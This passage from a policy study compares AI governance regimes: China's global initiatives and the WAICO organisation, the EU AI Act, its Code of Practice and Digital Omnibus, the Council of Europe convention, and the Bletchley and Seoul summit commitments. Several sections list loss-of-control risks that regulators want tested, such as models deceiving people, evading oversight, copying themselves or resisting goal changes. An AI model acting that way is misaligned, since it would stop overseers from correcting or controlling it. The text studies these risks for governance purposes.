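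Some of this concern has reached official documents. The technical document of February 2024 instructs providers to pay attention to long-term risks and be cautious with models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. It includes several tests for politically sensitive answers but none for these abilities. After version 2.0 of the framework came out, the regulator's website published a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang said the framework's aims included "the long-term survival of humanity". That is stronger language than Chinese regulators normally use, but it was a researcher's interpretation and created no new duty.

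### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. China then had it circulated to all UN members. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) submitted it under five agenda items, including those on cybercrime and the Biological Weapons Convention, though the initiative does not mention biological weapons.

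The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is only a few pages long. Most of its sentences begin with "we should", so it is hard to tell who is supposed to do what. The table separates what China asks of other countries from what it takes on itself.

| Principle | What others would have to do | What China undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever a state's size, strength or social system | Stop denying technology to states because of how they are governed | Nothing specific |
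| No exclusive groups, technological monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" | Lift export controls such as the American limits on chips | Nothing specific |
| Respect for national sovereignty | Obey local law when supplying AI abroad | The same duty for Chinese suppliers |
| AI always under human control | Build systems that people can review, monitor and trace | The same aim, without a test or date |
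| Testing based on levels of risk | Set up testing systems | The same aim, without any defined levels |
| More voice for developing countries | Give them a larger role and assistance | General support, without an amount |
| An international institution within the UN framework | Discuss creating one | Support for the discussions |

The phrase "social system" protects China as well as small countries. It means a one-party state should have the same access to AI as a democracy. The sovereignty principle matches China's domestic law. If suppliers must obey the laws of each country they serve, an American chatbot in China has to follow Chinese censorship rules.

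The demands about supply chains are the most concrete part of China's initiative, but China has not always followed them. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers need, with special scrutiny for advanced chips and for AI with military potential. It suspended them the next month under a truce with the United States. The initiative makes no exception for retaliation, though China could argue that it was responding to American restrictions.

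The initiative calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible with military AI. It is broader in scope than the Interim Measures but much weaker, since it has no deadline and no consequence for a government that ignores it.

### Offers to developing countries in 2024

China repeated these principles at the World AI Conference in July 2024, which issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (Kong, 2025) treats the declaration and the 2023 initiative as parts of one effort to promote inclusive cooperation with a central role for the UN. The declaration covers development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being. It is not a treaty and has no list of signatory states.

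According to Kong, China wanted its own forums because it thought the framework proposed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 excluded its views and those of developing countries. China did not endorse the summit's declaration for the same reason.

More practical offers followed in September, two months after the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building. Wang Yi presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at a meeting in New York that China had organised with Zambia, as described in AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024). The plan has ten actions in five areas:

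- AI and digital infrastructure
- joint research, open-source communities and uses of AI in industry
- training courses, in person and online
- data and language resources, so that AI works in more languages
- shared methods for testing, certifying and regulating AI.

Wang gave only one figure with a deadline in his speech, ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. Nearly 40 countries had already taken part in one workshop in Shanghai. Wang said China was "ready" to cooperate on infrastructure and joint research, but promised no money or computing power. He also proposed a "group of friends" at the UN to support this work, and China and Zambia launched the group in December 2024.

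The plan was a modest start. Workshops can help officials who have never written an AI policy, and better language data would help people whose languages chatbots handle badly. But ten workshops would not provide data centres or reliable electricity to countries that lack them.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, the Chinese government published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at the same Shanghai conference. The plan describes AI as an "international public good". It includes technology transfers, computing infrastructure and common standards for computing power, according to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation.

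Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that, before July 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its seat in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement, and eight more signed on 30 and 31 July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 signatories.

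| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
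| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that these states cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. This overstates their share of the population, which is about 40%, with China alone accounting for more than two-fifths of that share. The list does not include India, Nigeria or any G7 country.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. Its purposes are to make AI available to all, widen cooperation, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and address risks together. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with members that can supply it, help build capacity, and align members' rules and technical standards. It may deal only with civilian AI. Its listed functions don't include inspecting developers, testing models or punishing violations, so it could discuss catastrophic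 risk but has no obvious way to reduce it against a member's wishes.

The organisation has a Council, where members take decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present for a decision. They first try to reach consensus and, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if only 26 attended and all voted, 18 votes would pass a decision. These voting rules do not give China a veto.

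Members are to pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The scale sorts countries into ten classes, with an extra one for the least developed. The Council may also consider what each member can afford. With the Council's approval, WAICO can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. It can also earn revenue from projects. A member may leave with a year's notice.

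WAICO was not yet fully running in late 2026. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said on 9 November that 38 countries were founding members and that China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, 2026). The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, which Magliveras warns could leave WAICO with very few members at first. With only three members, two could hold a valid meeting and, if they agreed, decide for all three.

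Xi promised several kinds of practical help at the July 2026 conference. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, centres for applying AI with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training amounts to 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight per country if shared equally among the more than 130 developing countries in the Group of 77, a UN coalition.

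### Inclusion or influence

China and many of its partners present WAICO as a remedy for exclusion. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi calls it an answer to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres says that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The facts partly support this claim. The UN's advisory body had found that 118 countries belonged to none of the non-UN initiatives in its sample. Laos, Zambia and Cameroon were among them, and are now founding signatories of WAICO. Any state may apply, whatever its political system, and the voting rules would let the smaller members outvote China.

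Sceptics see WAICO as a way for China to spread its technology and standards. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative and notes that most members have limited technical abilities, which could lead them to adopt Chinese-led standards. Magliveras says that one state devised the organisation and has so far put it into effect. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese models and follows Chinese testing methods would find it expensive to switch later, even if nobody had forced it to adopt them.

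China also uses WAICO to answer the American chip controls. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's analysis, which contrasts an open approach led by China with an American one based on export controls and exclusive groups. The argument appeals to countries that Washington placed under a national cap in January 2025, even though the cap never took effect. The Global AI Governance Initiative predates the cap, but it came a year after the first major controls on chip sales to China, and its language on "unilateral coercive measures" closely fits those controls.

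The United States has taken the competition seriously. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* describes a draft State Department letter that would warn 35 countries against "duplicative initiatives". The letter names neither China nor WAICO, and officials had not sent it when the article appeared.

These two accounts are compatible, since a government can give smaller states a real vote and still expect to gain customers and diplomatic support. China has a good record on who may join but a weaker one on who drafts the texts, because the initiative, the action plans and the proposal for WAICO all came from Beijing. The benefits to members are hard to judge so far. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, published by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), says little is known about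 WAICO's funding or specific projects, and one of its contributors calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful".

China's most useful contribution may come from its companies. The Next Web reports that Alibaba's open Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. Developers in poorer countries can adapt these models without paying for access or asking another government's permission. But they still need chips to run the models, and China has few advanced chips to spare while American export controls limit its own supply.

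## Binding law in Europe: the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a general law on AI that applies across industries. Neither the United States nor China had such a law in 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, though its duties begin in stages that now run until August 2028. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature. The Act imposes detailed duties on companies, and fines for breaking them, whereas the treaty imposes general duties on states, which can mostly choose how to meet them.

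### Risk tiers in the AI Act

Most of the Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, building face-recognition databases from photographs scraped off the internet, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils (except for medical or safety reasons).

The next tier, high risk, includes systems that help decide who gets a job, a school place, a loan or asylum, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Suppliers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that their systems meet the requirements before selling them. Transparency rules apply to the tier below. Companies must, for example, tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and mark AI-generated content. The Act adds almost no new duties for other systems, such as spam filters.

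This scheme does little about catastrophic risk. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be classified as high-risk unless somebody used it for one of the listed purposes. The rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added after ChatGPT appeared, fill much of that gap.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many different products. Providers of these models must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk".

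That term means a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The preamble gives examples, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, models that copy themselves, and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model has such advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The presumption works like this:

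1. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the duty can begin before training ends.
2. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.
3. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.
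4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria such as test results, the quality of the training data and the number of users.

The last step partly addresses the problem with compute thresholds, since it can cover a small but capable model. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. It has reason to consider a change, because the research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025.

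Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including through red-teaming
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attack.

Unlike Biden's order, the Act makes the tests compulsory, and it requires providers to address what they find. But providers don't need permission to release a model, whereas releasing a public chatbot in China effectively requires it.

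Many companies modify models that others have trained, and treating each of them as a frontier developer would be excessive. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission therefore suggests that a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The rule is easy to apply but could miss a modification that uses little compute and removes a model's safeguards.

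### The AI Office and its powers

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model through the interface customers use or by examining the source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a model that seems dangerous. The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

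A provider that breaks the rules or ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for developers with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. For banned practices, the maximum is 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher.

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until a year later. Models already on the market by then, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

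### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't explain how to evaluate a model or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies one way to answer those questions. Independent experts wrote it after consulting around a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

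The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess. Three of them fall within the usual meaning of catastrophic risk.

| Risk | What the provider must look for |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes it much easier to obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse |
| Cyber offence | Whether it enables large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically |
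| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model, for instance because it deceives them, copies itself, seeks power or resists changes to its goals |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether it can change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through persuasion or deception |

For each risk, the company describes dangerous levels of capability and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model, estimates the risk, adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. It commits not to go ahead if the remaining risk is unacceptable. By release, it must normally send the AI Office a report with its reasoning and results. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

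Signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten days for a death. These deadlines are more precise than the Act's "without undue delay".

The code treats loss of control more seriously than China's 2024 framework did, because it requires companies to test for it now, while the framework only called for watching for it as a future possibility. But each company chooses its own danger levels. The code has no numerical pass marks like those in China's chatbot rules, so two developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both follow the code. The AI Office can object, but it may not read the company's report until the public is already using the model.

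Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in summer 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

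By 2026, the standards for complying with the high-risk rules were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would check compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them would have applied.

| Rules | Original date | After the Omnibus |
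|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
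| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

None of the 47 recitals explaining the regulation's changes proposes a delay or a higher threshold for general-purpose models. The European Union does note there that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a signatory is complying. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU.

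The new bans cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, with some exceptions, and to those built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to the recitals, the Commission should give the office enough permanent technical staff.

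The recitals also say that the changes keep the level of protection the same. That is hard to accept for the high-risk rules, because someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects in 2027 will lack protections that the original timetable would have provided. A supplier that sells the first unit of a system before the new deadline can also keep selling that system afterward without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Frontier developers got no such relief. The Omnibus therefore weakened the Act mainly on the everyday harms that lawmakers first designed it to address, and left its treatment of catastrophic risk largely intact.

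### Military and national security exemptions

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including systems from private contractors. According to the preamble, these systems are exempt because national security is each member state's responsibility under the EU's treaties, and because international law is the better framework for military AI.

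The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells the same system to civilian and military customers must also comply. But a targeting system that only armed forces use is exempt, however dangerous it is.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models used only internally. According to the preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the duties, but the article on scope refers to providers that place models on the EU market. A company that kept a powerful model for its own research could therefore argue that the Act did not apply to it.

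### Reach beyond the EU

The Act applies to any provider that supplies an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It also applies if only the system's output is used there. A Kenyan company that ranks job applicants for a French employer will have to meet the high-risk rules, even if its software runs only in Nairobi. Non-EU providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU, with an exception for some open-source models.

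Countries outside the EU, including Kenya and the United States, had no vote on the EU AI Act. Foreign companies could lobby, answer consultations and help draft the Code of Practice, but these options favour companies with staff to spare. People outside the EU may benefit from the Act when a developer makes a model safer for everyone, but its protections for people affected by AI are written for those in the EU.

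Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to other countries. Companies may follow the EU's rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and governments may copy the rules into their own laws.

There is a good case that EU rules for frontier models also affect users outside Europe. Training a frontier model costs so much that few developers would make a separate version for Europe, and a test for bioweapons knowledge is equally relevant everywhere. However, the large developers had started publishing their own safety policies before the EU's code of practice existed, so the code can't be the only reason for them. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld models that could process images from the EU, though its main dispute there was over data protection law.

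Other countries also appear to have copied parts of the EU AI Act. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would ban some uses of AI and create a high-risk tier. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Vietnam adopted a law with risk tiers in December 2025.

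Several countries have borrowed the EU's idea of risk tiers but have been selective about its duties and penalties. Even South Korea set its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the American figure. Other governments have moved further from the EU's approach. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and has no penalties for companies. Canada's bill, which resembled the EU's high-risk rules, lapsed in January 2025, and India decided later that year that it did not need a separate AI law. The EU's own delay gives other governments less reason to hurry.

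### Who negotiated the Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on AI was drafted by a wider group than the AI Act was. The Council of Europe lists its 46 members, the EU and 11 other states as participants. Seven of the 11 were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See. No African state took part, and Japan was the only participant from East Asia.

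The 11 outside states could speak but not vote, according to Swissinfo, a Swiss public news service. It warned during the talks that those putting their AI industry ahead of human rights might still get their way. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry attended as observers, but governments excluded them from the group that drafted the text, as EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) complained.

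### What states must do, and the choice over companies

The Council of Europe treaty (2024) requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must have measures to assess risks, let people complain about decisions made with AI, and consider whether to ban some uses. The treaty has no compute threshold or separate tier for frontier models. It generally exempts research on systems not yet available for use, so it would rarely apply to a frontier model in training.

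These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, Article 3 lets each state either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Each state must declare which option it has chosen.

Norway chose the first option when it signed, and Ukraine chose the second. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations to companies through the AI Act, so ratification added few new duties for businesses there.

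The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) says a state can satisfy the second option with administrative or even voluntary measures. A government could therefore comply by asking companies to follow a code of conduct, without creating any duty a court could enforce against them.

Enforcement against states is weak as well. Each party must set up independent oversight at home and report on its progress within two years of joining. A conference of the parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it can't impose fines. States settle disputes by negotiation.

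### Objections to the exemptions and the drafters' answers

The treaty excludes national defence entirely. Its exemption for national security is slightly narrower. A state does not have to apply the treaty to national security activities, but it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions when carrying them out.

Organisations protested against both exemptions, and the choice over companies, before governments had settled the text. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), backed by more than 90 organisations, called on negotiators to cover public and private actors equally and to drop blanket exemptions. AlgorithmWatch warned in an accompanying press release that a government could label face recognition in public spaces, AI at borders or the scanning of social media profiles as "national security". CAIDP, a research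 and advocacy group, was disappointed that the final draft did not fully cover private companies, whose systems it thought had the greatest impact.

The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, agreed with much of this. It unanimously called the different treatment of companies a "significant loophole" and urged member states to choose the first option.

The drafters answered these points in the explanatory report. The Council of Europe says there that every party must address private-sector risks, and that it expects states that choose the looser option to change their approach as their regulation develops. It also says that the treaty still covers civilian uses of systems that also have security uses, and ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. The defence exemption comes from the organisation's founding statute, which excludes defence from its remit. Thomas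 Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the negotiations, defended the treaty more generally in remarks quoted in ITU's *AI Governance Day*, saying it was meant to apply existing rights to AI, "not to reinvent the wheel".

The answer on defence is convincing, because the organisation could hardly regulate something outside its remit. The others are less convincing. Hoping that states will become stricter does not oblige them to do so. No international body can overrule a government's claim that its security is at stake, so the limits on the security exemption depend heavily on domestic courts and oversight bodies.

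### Signatures and ratifications

A signature shows that a state supports a treaty and may join it, but the treaty binds the state only after the state has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force. According to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch Treaty Database, a government register, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention by 23 October 2026, and only the EU had ratified it. Some accounts nonetheless list everyone who negotiated the convention as a signatory, or say that it already applies.

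| Position on 23 October 2026 | Who |
|---|---|
| Signed and ratified | EU |
| Signed only, Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Signed only, other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| Took part in the talks as non-members but did not sign | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru |

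No EU member state has signed the convention separately. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three of the 15 member states in the table. The treaty would then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, it would not be in force until 1 April 2027.

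States that took no part in the negotiations can join only by invitation, after the convention has entered into force and with the consent of every existing party. A single party's objection could therefore keep out Kenya or India.

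## Voluntary commitments: the AI safety summits, the G7 code and the OECD principles

Two years after the Council of Europe opened its convention for signature, the treaty still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force. Voluntary commitments avoid that wait because no parliament has to approve them. The host of a summit usually drafts a text, other governments ask for changes, and the host publishes the result with a list of the countries that support it. Companies join by letting a government add their names to a published list.

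A signatory that breaks such a promise mainly risks its reputation. A company may get bad press, lose the trust of its staff or give lawmakers a reason to regulate it, and a government may find others less willing to cooperate. That pressure works only when outsiders can tell that a signatory has broken its promise, which depends on how the text is worded and what signatories publish. Lawmakers can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, as California and the EU have partly done with the company pledges from the Seoul summit.

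### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its main achievement was getting the United States and China, along with 26 other countries and the EU, to endorse the same warning of catastrophic harm from AI.

The promises that follow the warning are much looser. In the text published by the UK government, signatories set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country to deal with them. They also recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", so a government that passed no law could still say it was following the declaration. The declaration gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

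A smaller group, without China, discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Britain had just set up the world's first AI safety institute and wanted to examine new models before their release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four major developers agreed to this testing at the summit, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the institute access. The summit had not set a deadline. A few months later, the American institute avoided some of these problems by signing written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

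The most influential document from Bletchley may have been the UK government's guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which described nine practices for company safety policies. The first was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance what level of risk would be too high and what it will do if a model reaches that level. Six months later, this idea became the core of the company pledges in Seoul.

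### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments agreed three texts there, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces them in full.

Leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley agreed the Seoul Declaration on the first day. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The declaration describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and supports creating more safety institutes. It refers to a "broad range of risks" without naming any that could cause a catastrophe. In an annex, the leaders said they intended to build a network of institutes that would share information about models, monitor incidents and develop tests together.

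Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement on the second day. Compared with Bletchley, the list of signatories gained Mexico and New Zealand but lost Brazil, China and Ireland. Chinese officials took part in the ministers' discussions in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign.

The ministers' statement described what a dangerous model could do more fully than any other summit text. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model that meaningfully helped non-state actors, such as terrorists, to make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised such risks in a model that evaded human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying itself and adapting without permission.

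The ministers planned to work out thresholds at which these risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The British press release described this as an agreement to develop shared thresholds, a stronger commitment than the ministers had signed. The Paris summit ended in February 2025 without agreed thresholds, and its main statement did not mention the task.

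### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The companies made more definite promises than the governments. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day in Seoul. They included most of the leading American developers, as well as Mistral AI (France), Cohere (Canada), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China). Magic, Nvidia and two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later.

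AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight paragraphs. A company that follows them would go through these steps:

1. It assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards. It explains how it chose them, gives examples and checks how close each model is to crossing one.
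3. It says which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
4. It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and continues only if the remaining risk stays below it. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. It gives people responsibility for all this, and publishes how it is carrying out the commitments. It can withhold sensitive details from the public but should still share them with trusted bodies, such as its home government.

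Suppose a company decides that a model must not give an untrained person real help in making a known pathogen. It tests a new model and finds that the model gives such help. The company then adds filters that block dangerous answers and asks specialists to try to get around them. The company can release the model if the specialists fail, but if they keep succeeding, it has to hold the model back until it finds better safeguards.

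Each company was to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework describing its thresholds and procedures. This was unusually easy to check for a voluntary commitment, since anyone could see whether a company had published its framework.

The contents are harder to judge because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The definition of frontier AI is also a problem because it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A model can therefore drop out of the commitments when competitors overtake it, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who supported the pledge, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

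### How many companies complied

Most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, failed to fulfil at least one part of the pledge by the deadline, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The finding comes from a tracker that The Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, published soon afterwards. xAI had only a draft at that point, and the version cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is dated 20 August 2025, six months late.

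More companies had published by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker run by a research group that tests AI models, gave this picture of all 20 signatories in December 2025:

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
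| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

That is ten of the original 16 and two of the four later signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures because it includes IBM and Samsung. It also notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

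The pledge probably had some effect. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that over half of the 12 frameworks came out in 2025, the year of the deadline. Some of those companies might have written one anyway, since EU rules were also coming, but a shared deadline and a public list made it more awkward not to.

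A company can publish a weak framework, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could have scored much higher without waiting for better science.

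The weakest parts were those that bear most directly on catastrophe. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. On loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

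These scores measure what companies wrote and are weak evidence of what they did. A careless developer with a good document would outscore a careful one with a short document. Stelling and colleagues also accept that a young industry may naturally fall short of standards that airlines took decades to develop. Their criticism of vague wording is more serious, because nobody can hold a company to a threshold that has no definite meaning.

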